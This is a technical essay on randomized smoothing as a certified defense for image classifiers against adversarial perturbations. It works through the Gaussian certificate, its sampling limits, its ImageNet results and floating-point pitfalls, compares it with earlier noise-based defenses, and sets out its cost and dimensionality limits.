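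A particular classifier can still be far more robust than its certificate indicates. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with $\sigma=1$, in which $f$ returns label 1 everywhere except on an interval around zero. If the interval runs from −0.61 to 0.61, noisy copies of $x=0$ get label 1 in 54% of draws, so the certified radius is 0.1. But label 1's share is lowest at $x=0$, so the vote returns label 1 everywhere and no perturbation can change the result.

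### Checking the formula on a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two labels provides a test, because its distance to the decision boundary is known. In the earlier example, the boundary lies 0.5 away, and noise with $\sigma=0.1$ changes the score by a standard deviation of 0.1. This makes $p_A=\Phi(5)$ and

$$R=0.1\times\Phi^{-1}\big(\Phi(5)\big)=0.5.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, the probability drops to $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, and the radius is again 0.5. In general,

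$$p_A=\Phi\Big(\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\Big),\qquad R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

For a linear classifier, the noise level cancels, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. Smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged, but the votes are enough to calculate this distance without using the weights. The same calculation works for a network whose boundary nobody can describe, although the radius is then usually smaller than the true distance.

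### Estimating the radius from samples

For a real network, $p_A$ has to come from samples. The certification procedure that Cohen and colleagues use works as follows:

1. Draw $n_0=100$ noisy copies of the image, run the base classifier on each, and take the most common label as a guess for $A$.
2. Draw $n=100{,}000$ new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ from the count, using a method that overestimates the true probability at most a share $\alpha=0.001$ of the time.
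4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses new copies to avoid a selection effect. If two labels are exactly tied, whichever leads after 100 draws will have about 54% of them on average, and using the same draws to estimate its probability would make it look like a real winner. On new draws, it averages 50%. The new draws also make a wrong guess in step 1 harmless. A label that isn't the true winner has a probability of at most one half, so the procedure abstains unless the bound in step 3 fails.

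The bound comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934. The method rules out every value of $p_A$ under which a count as high as the observed one would occur with probability $\alpha$ or less, and takes the smallest value that remains. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get label $A$, the bound is about 0.897, and with $\sigma=0.25$ the radius is 0.316 instead of the 0.320 that $p_A=0.9$ would give. With 900 out of 1,000, the radius falls to about 0.28.

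Sampling costs more when the copies nearly all agree. In the best case, all $n$ copies get label $A$. A true probability $p$ would produce this result with probability $p^n$, so the method rules out every $p$ with $p^n\le\alpha$, leaving

$$\underline{p_A}=\alpha^{1/n}=0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx 0.99993,\qquad R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)\approx 3.8\,\sigma.$$

This is the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify, even if the base classifier gives label $A$ to every possible image. More draws raise the ceiling slowly:

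| Draws, all agreeing | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues give a rounded figure of about 100,000 draws for certifying $4\sigma$, but the same formula gives about 218,000. The ceiling also affects the linear example, where the true radius is 0.5. With $\sigma=0.1$, that radius is $5\sigma$, and 100,000 draws can certify only 0.38. With $\sigma=0.5$, it is only $1\sigma$, and the same number of draws can certify nearly all of it.

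Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, reports that these settings are still standard practice. He points out that a fixed number of draws is often wasteful, since ten might be enough to show that an image can't be certified at the radius of interest. But the Clopper-Pearson bound's error guarantee covers only a single test. Someone who kept adding draws and testing again until the image passed would get several chances to be wrong. Voráček instead uses bounds that hold simultaneously after every draw, so the procedure can stop as soon as the answer is clear and still maintain its overall error rate.

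### The result on ImageNet

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certified radius is useful only if that classifier recognizes noisy images. A network trained on clean images alone usually doesn't, as the random self-ensemble tests had shown. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on images with Gaussian noise of the same level $\sigma$ as in the vote.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 smoothed with $\sigma=0.25$ reached 49% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, which is the share of test images for which the procedure returned the correct label and a radius of at least 0.5. Its clean accuracy was 67%. The 18-point difference consists of images that received the correct label but a smaller certified radius. Some of these may well be robust at 0.5, even though the procedure did not prove it.

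Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so an attacker limited to an L2 radius of 0.5 can change one value by 127 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by 4 levels each. Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ across the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph has an L2 length of about 97, nearly 200 times that radius.

The 49% is an estimate because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong and because Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 images. Their correction for false certificates gives 99% confidence that at least 48.2% of those images are both correctly classified and robust. The sample size matters more, since testing 500 images gives the estimated accuracy on all of ImageNet a standard error of about 2.2 points.

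The sampling ceiling also helps explain why certifying larger radii takes more noise. With $\sigma=0.25$, no image can get a radius above 0.95. The paper's summary table lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 for $\sigma=0.50$, but this is a misprint, since the ceiling for that noise level is 1.91. The appendix shows that the 19% belongs to the $\sigma=1.00$ model, which has only 44% clean accuracy.

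At the time, smoothing was the only certified defense shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. Other methods had to analyze the network layer by layer or through its weights, which became impractical for large networks. Smoothing only has to run the network many times, although 100,000 runs took 110 seconds per image.

### Why averaging over the noise can't overturn it

An expectation over transformation (EOT) attack on a vote searches for the $\delta$ that most lowers the expected share of label $A$. The theorem gives a lower bound on this share for every $\delta$ shorter than $R$, however the attacker found it. Label $A$ therefore still wins if the attacker knows the weights and $\sigma$, averages over any number of draws, and has the exact gradient of the expected vote.

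Masked gradients don't affect the certificate, because it comes from counting the labels the classifier gives to noisy copies of the clean image, which involves no gradients or attacks.

Outside the certified radius, attacks can still succeed. Cohen and colleagues ran a PGD-style attack on their ImageNet classifier with $\sigma=0.25$, using images that the classifier labeled correctly with a certified radius $R$. The attack found an adversarial example within $1.5R$ for 17% of the images and within $2R$ for 53%. A stronger attack might succeed on more of them.

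Salman and colleagues used EOT for defense. They generated adversarial examples during training by attacking the average probability, then certified the resulting networks with the same theorem. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. Adversarial training alone provides no guarantee, but here it only has to produce a base classifier that predicts the same label under noise, and the certification procedure checks whether it does.

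The guarantee is also narrower than the word "robust" suggests. It covers only perturbations of one particular image, measured by L2 size, and ensures only that the label stays the same. If the vote mislabels the clean image, the procedure may certify the wrong label, so certified accuracy counts only correct labels.

### Errors in a finite vote

The certificate describes $g$, but a deployed classifier must estimate $g$'s output from a limited number of noisy draws, so its prediction can differ from $g$'s even when the certificate is correct. Cohen and colleagues limit this error with a separate prediction procedure. It draws $n$ noisy copies of the input, finds the two most common labels, and returns the leading one only if two equally likely labels would produce a lead that large with probability at most $\alpha$. Otherwise it abstains. With two labels, 100 draws and $\alpha=0.001$, the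 leader needs at least 67 votes.

This procedure returns a label other than $g(x)$ with probability at most $\alpha$. On clean ImageNet images with $\sigma=0.25$, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because $g$ misclassifies most of the images it abstained on with 100 draws. A prediction with 100 draws took 0.15 seconds, so a service can answer queries quickly and run the slower certification only when it needs a radius.

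Within the certified radius, an attacker can make the procedure abstain, but will very rarely make it return a wrong label. Suppose label $A$ has 90% of the vote on the clean image, and the attacker uses a perturbation nine-tenths as long as the certified radius. In the worst case, this lowers $A$'s share to $\Phi(0.128)$, or about 55%. Label $A$ is still the correct output of $g$, but with 100 draws it gets the 67 votes it needs only about 1% of the time, so the procedure nearly always abstains. With 10,000 draws, the procedure almost always returns $A$. If abstentions are a concern, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which $A$ keeps a comfortable lead.

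A plain majority vote, which never abstains, would be less safe. At the same 55%, it returns the wrong label around 15% of the time with about 100 draws.

The draws also have to be independent of the perturbation. If a vote always uses the same 100 noise vectors, an attacker who knows them can fit a perturbation to them. Drawing fresh noise for each query prevents this. Secrecy about the draws therefore helps keep the finite vote close to $g$, but the robustness of $g$ itself doesn't depend on it.

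### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that rounding can produce false certificates. In its simplest example, the input is a single pixel value, and the base classifier subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns label 1 if the result exactly equals the input. In exact arithmetic, the label would always be 1. On a computer, rounding leaves traces of the value the noise was added to. The test succeeds for practically every noisy copy of 210/255 but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0.

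With $\sigma=0.5$, the usual sampling procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, but the vote at 0, only 0.82 away, gives the other label. The theorem is correct, but its assumption about the noise fails here because the two sets of rounded samples overlap far less than the exact Gaussians do. Voráček and Hein extend the trick to CIFAR-10 and construct a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, even though each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Someone could use such a classifier to cheat on a certification test.

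They also provide a fix for images. Pixel values come in whole brightness levels, so the procedure can round the noisy image to whole levels too. Instead of adding noise and then rounding, it draws each rounded value directly, using probabilities computed to high precision. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using ordinary networks that weren't built to exploit rounding, the fix changed certified accuracy by at most half a percentage point at every noise level and radius.

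## What the earlier defenses could have proved

Random self-ensembles (RSE) and region-based classification both ran a network on noisy copies of an image in 2017, before anyone had proved a guarantee for such a method. Neither paper calculates a certified radius, so the radii given here are new calculations that apply the later theorems to the published settings.

### Counting the votes of a random self-ensemble

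On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues add Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.2$ to the pixels and also add noise before each inner convolution layer. Only the pixel noise fits the Gaussian theorem directly, but the theorem still applies because Cohen and colleagues prove it for any base classifier, including a randomized one. The network and its inner noise layers can therefore serve together as the base classifier, and $p_A$ is the probability, over both kinds of noise, that a single run returns label $A$.

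RSE would need one change. Instead of adding up probabilities, it would have to record the top label of each run and count votes. The best case is a unanimous vote. With an error rate of 0.001, and with the label chosen on separate runs beforehand, a unanimous vote proves these radii:

| Runs, all giving the same label | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.464 | None |
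| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0006 |
| 50 | 0.871 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.76 |

Liu and colleagues found that 10 runs gave good enough accuracy on clean images. A proof needs at least 10 runs, all returning the same label. If label $A$ had exactly half of the probability, 10 runs would all return it about once in 1,024 tries, which is just under the permitted error rate. With nine runs, this would happen once in 512 tries, which is too often.

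The 50 runs that RSE normally uses would have been enough for a modest guarantee. C&W fooled the undefended network with an average L2 distortion of 0.21, and a unanimous vote of 50 rules out adversarial perturbations up to 0.23. But one dissenting run lowers the radius to 0.19, and with fewer than 37 votes out of 50 there is no certificate. Liu and colleagues report accuracies rather than vote shares, so we can't tell how many images would have received a certificate. For ResNeXt, their second CIFAR-10 network, they used input noise of only 0.1, which halves every radius in the table.

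These radii are consistent with the later attacks on RSE. PGD reduced RSE's accuracy to about 31% with an L∞ limit of 0.035. A change of that size in all 3,072 coordinates has an L2 length of 1.9, which is larger than the radius that even 100,000 unanimous runs could certify.

RSE could also have kept its averaged probabilities, because Cohen and colleagues point to a more general result that covers the average of any score between 0 and 1. If label $A$ has an average probability $\bar p$ above one half, the averaged prediction can't change within a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\bar p)$. But $\bar p$ also has to be estimated from samples, and an average of arbitrary scores is harder to bound than a vote count. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, 50 runs that all give label $A$ a probability near 1 are enough to prove a radius of about 0.13, and 100,000 such runs are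 enough to prove about 0.50.

### Two overlapping cubes

The worst-case argument for Gaussian noise also works for region-based classification, where the geometry is simpler because the noise is uniform over a cube of half-width $r$.

Take the cube around $x$ and the cube around $x+\delta$. In coordinate $i$, both cover an interval of width $2r$, and the shift moves a share $|\delta_i|/2r$ of the first interval out of the second. With $r=0.02$, a shift of 0.004 leaves 90% of the interval in common. The coordinates are independent, so the share of the first cube that also lies in the second is

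$$V(\delta)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}\Big(1-\frac{|\delta_i|}{2r}\Big),$$

or zero if any coordinate moves by more than $2r$.

Now let an opponent design the base classifier, as long as label $A$ gets a share $p_A$ of the cube around $x$. The opponent puts as much of label $A$ as possible in the part that the second cube misses, which has share $1-V$, and gives other labels to the part that only the second cube covers. Label $A$'s share at $x+\delta$ is therefore at least

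$$p_A-(1-V),$$

and it keeps its majority as long as $V>\tfrac32-p_A$.

A product of factors like these is never smaller than 1 minus the sum of the losses. For example, $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, and $1-0.1-0.1=0.8$. So $V\ge 1-\|\delta\|_1/2r$, and the label can't change if

$$\|\delta\|_1<2r\Big(p_A-\frac12\Big).$$

This is a certified radius in L1, and it can't exceed $r$ even if every point in the cube gets the same label. The limit is therefore 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, that is a total change of about 5 brightness levels across all 3,072 color values. An attacker could reach that limit by changing one color value of one pixel.

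The C&W perturbations that Cao and Gong measured were much larger. Their average L2 size was about 0.18 on CIFAR-10, nine times the limit there, and about 2.0 on MNIST, almost seven times the limit there. Their L1 sizes were at least as large, because a perturbation's L1 size is never below its L2 size.

More draws would have barely helped. Cao and Gong already used 1,000 points per prediction, and if all of them get the same label, the provable radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.0197, or 99% of the limit. Gaussian noise has no such limit because it can reach any point in space, so more unanimous draws always increase the provable radius a little.

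The calculation assumes a full cube, but the defense cuts the cube off at pixel values of 0 and 1. If the defense had drawn points from the full cube and clipped them afterward, the clipping would have been part of the base classifier, and the bound would hold exactly. Cutting the cube first makes the noise depend on the image. Around a mostly black digit, the guaranteed share then falls about twice as fast when many pixels change slightly, and the limit on MNIST drops from 0.3 to about 0.21.

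### How the bound compares with published work

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) use uniform noise as a warm-up example in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. They divide the space into the same regions and get an L1 radius of $2p\gamma-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the half-width of the cube and $p$ is the winning label's share. This is the formula above in different notation. They call the radius inadequate, because noise with a bounded range can't certify more than its own half-width.

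*TSS* (2020) gives a condition that also uses the runner-up's share $p_B$:

$$1-\frac{p_A-p_B}{2}<\prod_i\Big(1-\frac{|\delta_i|}{2r}\Big).$$

Setting $p_B=1-p_A$ turns the left side into $\tfrac32-p_A$, as before. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) states the result as a limit on slope. Under uniform noise, a label's share changes by at most $1/(2r)$ per unit of L1 distance.

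Uniform noise was a good choice for L1, but Cao and Gong's cube was too small. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used uniform noise to certify 55% of ImageNet images at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 25% at a radius of 4.0. The best earlier method, which used Laplace noise, certified 48% and 14%. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 4.0 requires a half-width above 4, at least 200 times the half-width Cao and Gong used on CIFAR-10.

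Yang and colleagues could use such wide noise only because they trained their networks on it. Cao and Gong used a network trained without noise, and their rule for protecting its clean accuracy also kept the provable radius close to zero.

### Moving every pixel by one level

The cube does worse still in L∞, the measure that most of the attacks on random defenses used. Suppose an attacker changes all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255, a single brightness level. Each coordinate keeps about 90% of its interval, so the cubes share

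$$\Big(1-\frac{1/255}{0.04}\Big)^{3072}\approx 10^{-138}$$

of their volume. The bound needs more than half. A unanimous vote can rule out one-level changes to any 6 of the 3,072 values, but not to any 7.

In general, a change of size $s$ in every coordinate leaves enough overlap only if

$$s<2r\Big(1-\big(\tfrac32-p_A\big)^{1/d}\Big),$$

which matches the L∞ radius of Lee and colleagues. For a unanimous vote on CIFAR-10, the limit is about 0.002 of a brightness level. On MNIST, with its much larger cube and only 784 pixels, it's about 0.14 of a level. Image files store whole levels, so neither certificate rules out any real attack that changes every pixel.

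The shape of the noise causes much of the problem. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.0115. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an input receive the same label, Gaussian noise with that standard deviation certifies an L2 radius of 0.044, while the uniform noise certifies only 0.0005. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the length of the shift matters. Uniform noise fills a cube, and the overlap between the original and shifted cubes shrinks with each coordinate that moves. Even a short perturbation can therefore remove much of the overlap when it is spread over thousands of coordinates.

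A small certificate doesn't by itself mean that the vote is fragile, because the certificate has to hold even for base classifiers far stranger than a trained network. But the OptMargin attack had already cut the vote's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5% with an average distortion of 1.13 brightness levels per value, so even a better theorem could not have certified most of those images at that distance.

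### Why resizing and pruning have no such certificate

Both calculations require some noisy copies of $x$ to also be possible noisy copies of $x+\delta$, so that the base classifier can't treat the two images entirely differently. Random resizing doesn't provide this overlap.

Resizing and padding turn an image into one of 12,528 pictures, each with fixed pixel values. A slightly perturbed image produces another 12,528, which almost always share no picture with the first set. An opponent can design a network that labels every picture in the first set correctly and every one in the second wrongly. Even a unanimous vote on the clean image therefore proves nothing about how the network classifies other images, however close they are. Using more patterns wouldn't change this as long as the two sets don't overlap.

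Random padding mixes an image with shifted copies of itself. If a picture stays at 299 pixels, it has 33 possible positions along each side of the canvas, and a copy shifted one pixel sideways shares 32 of them. The overlap argument could then certify the vote against small shifts, the sort of guarantee that *TSS* develops for image transformations. But Xie and colleagues wanted protection against small changes in pixel values, and random positions don't create overlap between images that differ in that way.

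Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) has the same problem inside the network. It scales each surviving activation by a factor that depends on the sizes of all the activations in the layer, so if a perturbation changes their total even slightly, every surviving activation changes slightly too. The pruned layer from $x$ then never equals the one from $x+\delta$, even when SAP keeps the same units.

The probabilities also depend on the input. Proving a limit on how much an attacker can change them would require a bound on how much the earlier layers magnify a perturbation, and no useful bound existed for large networks. With pixel noise, by contrast, the defender chooses the distribution, and the attacker can only shift its center.

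Total variance minimization, one of Guo and colleagues' random transformations, comes closer. It discards a random half of the pixel values and rebuilds the picture from the rest. If the attacker changes one value, the defense discards that value half of the time and produces the same picture as it would have without the change. A certificate needs more than this 50% overlap, so even a unanimous vote guarantees nothing. If the defense kept only 10% of the values, the overlap would be 90% after one change and 53% after six. A unanimous vote would then guarantee the prediction against any change to up to six values. Lee and colleagues prove this type of guarantee, for a limited number of altered values, using a different kind of noise that replaces some values at random.

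A defender who prefers resizing or pruning can still get a Gaussian certificate by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels first and treating the resizing or pruning as part of the random base classifier. The certificate comes entirely from the added noise, and the other randomness helps only if it makes the votes agree more often.

### From differential privacy to the exact radius

The first proof used differential privacy, which limits how much one record in a database can affect a published result. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, published in February 2018, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. They called their method PixelDP.

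PixelDP adds a noise layer to the network, runs it several times with new noise each time, and averages the score of each label. RSE does nearly the same. PixelDP also computes upper and lower limits for each average, which account for the finite number of runs, and proves a theorem about what those limits imply. Lecuyer and colleagues aim for a network whose scores can change only by a bounded amount when the input changes slightly.

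For any two images $x$ and $x'$ within a distance $L$, the privacy condition says that every set $S$ of possible outputs satisfies

$$\Pr[F(x)\in S]\le e^{u}\,\Pr[F(x')\in S]+v,$$

where $F$ is the noisy network and $u$ and $v$ are small when the noise is large compared with $L$. The same inequality holds for average scores between 0 and 1. Using it in both directions, the winning score can't fall below $(p_A-v)/e^{u}$, and a rival's can't rise above $e^{u}p_B+v$. The label therefore stays the same if

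$$p_A>e^{2u}p_B+(1+e^{u})\,v.$$

With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the standard privacy formula for Gaussian noise gives a radius of about 0.10 for the best choice of $u$ and $v$. The exact radius is 0.32. Most of the gap arises because the privacy condition describes the difference between two Gaussian distributions with only two numbers.

Later in 2018, Li and colleagues obtained a larger radius using Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how different two distributions are. For two Gaussian clouds a distance $L$ apart, the divergence of order $a$ is $aL^2/2\sigma^2$, and passing the clouds through a classifier can't increase it. Turning a 90:10 vote into a tie requires a minimum divergence, and therefore a minimum $L$. In the same example, the best choice of $a$ gives a radius of about 0.26.

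Cohen and colleagues then derived a tight guarantee by directly finding the worst possible base classifier. They credit Lecuyer and colleagues with the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, but call both earlier guarantees loose because the smoothed classifier is always more robust than either one indicates.

Liu and colleagues point out that their RSE paper appeared two months before PixelDP. But they explained RSE through regularization and ensemble learning, which could not have led to a certificate. PixelDP's privacy analysis instead bounded how far the distribution of outputs can move when the input changes.

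Cohen and colleagues group RSE with region-based classification as similar techniques whose inventors proposed them "as heuristic defenses" and proved no guarantees. Yang and colleagues count the two papers as the first proposals of randomized smoothing. That description fits region-based classification well, since it already took a vote over points around the input, but it fits RSE less exactly, because RSE averages probabilities and also puts noise inside the network.

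### What changed between the heuristic and the proof

| | Region-based classification | RSE | Gaussian smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Uniform within a small cube | Gaussian on the pixels and inside the network | Gaussian on the pixels |
| Object of the analysis | Labels around adversarial examples | Loss during training | Share of the vote around the clean image |
| Runs per image | 1,000 | 50 | 100,000 to certify |
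| Claim | Chosen attacks succeed less often or need larger changes | Accuracy stays higher under C&W | No perturbation within the radius changes the label, with a 0.1% chance of error in the certificate |

RSE needed only a minor change to its noise. Its pixel noise already had the right distribution, and its network had already learned to recognize noisy images. Someone could have certified Liu and colleagues' trained network without changing its weights, by running it more times on each image and counting the labels it returned.

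Region-based classification would have needed more changes to prove robustness. It already ran the network enough times, but it needed much wider noise or a rounder noise distribution, and a network trained to handle that noise.

For both defenses, it mattered that researchers switched from analyzing the area around adversarial examples to analyzing the area around the clean image. Cao and Gong's evidence covered only the attacks that had produced their adversarial examples, whereas counting votes around the clean image involves no attack.

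The proof doesn't depend on the attacker being unable to predict the noise either, and Levine and Feizi removed the randomness from one version of it. Their method splits each pixel's brightness range in two and replaces the pixel's value with the middle of the part that contains it. Two images become identical after this step unless a split point falls between their values at some pixel. The chance of that happening at a given pixel is proportional to the size of the change there. Adding up these chances gives the same L1 bound as uniform noise, even if all the pixels share one split point. Since brightness comes in whole levels, a computer can try every split point that matters. When the split points cover exactly the brightness range, 255 runs are enough to compute the vote exactly, with no random sampling and therefore no chance of sampling error.

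## What the guarantee costs and where it stops

A useful certificate needs a base classifier that recognizes very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues point out that in high dimension, the distributions of clean and noisy images hardly overlap, so if a network is trained only on clean images, its training data includes nothing like the noisy images it must classify for the vote.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), a network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images reached 69.8% certified accuracy at an L1 radius of 0.5 with uniform noise. A network trained on clean images reached 10.2%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes.

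The training noise should also match the noise in the vote. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks at other noise levels but took the vote at $\sigma=0.5$, certified accuracy fell. Training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much.

### Clean accuracy against radius

These are Cohen and colleagues' results for ImageNet. The last column is $3.81\sigma$, the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify for any image.

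| Noise level σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% | 3.81 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Smoothing lowers that by about 9 percentage points at the lowest noise level and 32 at the highest, where the classifier mislabels more than half of clean images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy also falls with more noise, from 83% at $\sigma=0.12$ to 47% at $\sigma=1.00$, but the certified radii grow. No image is certified at a radius of 0.5 with $\sigma=0.12$, while 14% are certified at a radius of 1.5 with $\sigma=1.00$.

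More noise lowers the share of the vote needed to certify a given radius. A radius of 0.5 requires 97.7% of the vote with $\sigma=0.25$, 84% with $\sigma=0.5$ and 69% with $\sigma=1$. But the extra noise also makes the votes less accurate, and at radius 0.5 on ImageNet this loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of the lower requirement.

Papers often report the best result at each radius, which can mislead because those results come from different classifiers. A defender has to choose one classifier, and no single one achieves both 67% clean accuracy and 12% at radius 3.0.

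### 100,000 runs for one certificate

Each certificate takes 100,100 runs of the network and covers a single image. On CIFAR-10 this took 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, or about 42 hours for the whole test set. On ImageNet it took 110 seconds per image, so the 500 images that Cohen and colleagues tested need about 15 hours, and the full validation set of 50,000 would need 64 days.

Using 10,000 draws instead of 100,000 cuts the time by a factor of ten and lowers the ceiling only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.20\sigma$. The trade is good for small radii but not near the ceiling, where a few votes for other classes decide the result.

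### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a classifier's true accuracy at a given radius, apart from the small chance of a false certificate. Accuracy under the best known attack is an upper bound. For smoothed classifiers, these bounds can be far apart. For example, Cohen and colleagues' attack on ImageNet failed on 47% of the images at twice their certified radius.

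Salman and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 steps of PGD on the probability averaged over noise draws. With one draw per step, the attack did worse than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. More draws made the attack stronger and brought accuracy under attack closer to the certified figure. They counted an abstention as a failure of the classifier, so the attack could succeed just by making the vote close. A defender who uses more draws for each prediction abstains less often and does better in this test.

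The gap comes partly from the certificate's worst-case assumption about the base classifier and partly from the finite number of noise samples, which limits the radius that can be certified. Beyond that limit, certified accuracy is zero however robust the classifier is.

### Averaged gradients as a training method

Salman and colleagues also use this attack to train the base classifier. Each training step works as follows:

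1. Draw $m$ noise vectors $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$ for a training image $x$ with label $y$.
2. Take a few attack steps to find an image $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that raises $-\log\big(\tfrac1m\sum_i F(x'+\delta_i)_y\big)$, where $F(\cdot)_y$ is the probability the network gives to the right label. Keep the same noise vectors at every step.
3. Add those noise vectors to $x'$ and train the network on the $m$ noisy copies.

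On CIFAR-10 they used up to 8 noise vectors and 10 steps, so each training image could need 80 extra gradient computations. These are their results there, with the best model for each L2 radius:

| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| Attack on the average | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| Attack on the average, with pre-training and unlabeled images | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

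Extra data raises certified accuracy at small radii but has almost no effect from radius 1.0 upward. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0 and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5, while clean accuracy fell slightly for some models. Training against a larger $\epsilon$ raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers it at small ones.

Certified accuracy can rise because a classifier is more robust or because its robustness is easier to prove, and at least part of the gain here comes from greater robustness. The new CIFAR-10 classifiers' certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on their robust accuracy, was higher than the accuracy that Cohen and colleagues' classifiers kept under attack, which is an upper bound on theirs.

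It is less clear how much of the gain comes from averaging. The ImageNet models used a single noise vector and one or two attack steps, so there was nothing to average within a step. But on CIFAR-10, models trained with more noise vectors tended to get higher certified accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier, which ignores the noise, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy at every radius.

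### Small changes to every pixel

All these radii measure L2 size, while most attacks on the earlier defenses had an L∞ limit. Changing each of $d$ values by $s$ gives a perturbation of L2 length $s\sqrt d$, so an L2 radius $R$ guarantees an L∞ radius of only

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt d}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55. Salman and colleagues used this conversion to certify 68.2% of images against changes of 2 brightness levels, with 86.2% clean accuracy. The best earlier result they list was 63.8%. A limit of 8 levels requires an L2 radius of 1.74, and they certify about 24% of images at that radius. PGD adversarial training keeps 47% accuracy under attack at the same limit, but without a proof.

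An ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 388. If every value changes by the same amount, the headline radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 0.0013 per value, or a third of one brightness level. That is too little to rule out any real attack that changes every value. Covering changes of up to 8 levels per value requires an L2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 draws agree, certifying that radius requires a $\sigma$ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

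Another noise distribution might seem to offer a way out. Yang and colleagues derived a best shape of noise for each measure of size, under certain conditions, and for L1 it is a cube. But Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a limit for every noise distribution. If the noise guarantees a radius $r$ in the $p$-norm for all base classifiers, with $p>2$, then its variance in 99% of the pixels must be at least a constant times

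$$d^{\,1-2/p}\,r^2\,\frac{1-g}{g^2},$$

where $g$ is the gap between the scores of the top two labels. For L∞, $p$ is infinite and the variance grows in proportion to $d$. The standard deviation therefore grows with $\sqrt d$, exactly as it does for Gaussian noise. A better shape can improve the constant but not this growth. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each pixel, and finds that Gaussian noise already has essentially the best dependence on $d$.

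Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information in a high-resolution image. Whether it does depends on how much of that information is in fine detail. Cohen and colleagues show how to turn a classifier for small images into one for images twice as wide and twice as high, by averaging each block of four pixels first. Averaging halves the noise, so the new classifier tolerates twice the $\sigma$ and gets twice the L2 radius from the same votes. The L∞ radius stays the same because $\sqrt d$ also doubles.

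Higher resolution therefore doesn't have to shrink an L∞ certificate, but a defender who relies on averaging loses the extra detail. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels shrinks a photograph from 224 pixels across to 32 and reduces the noise from 3.2 to 0.46. Certifying 8 levels on ImageNet this way is as hard as recognizing thumbnails through noise of 0.46, which is difficult but not unreasonable with 1,000 classes.

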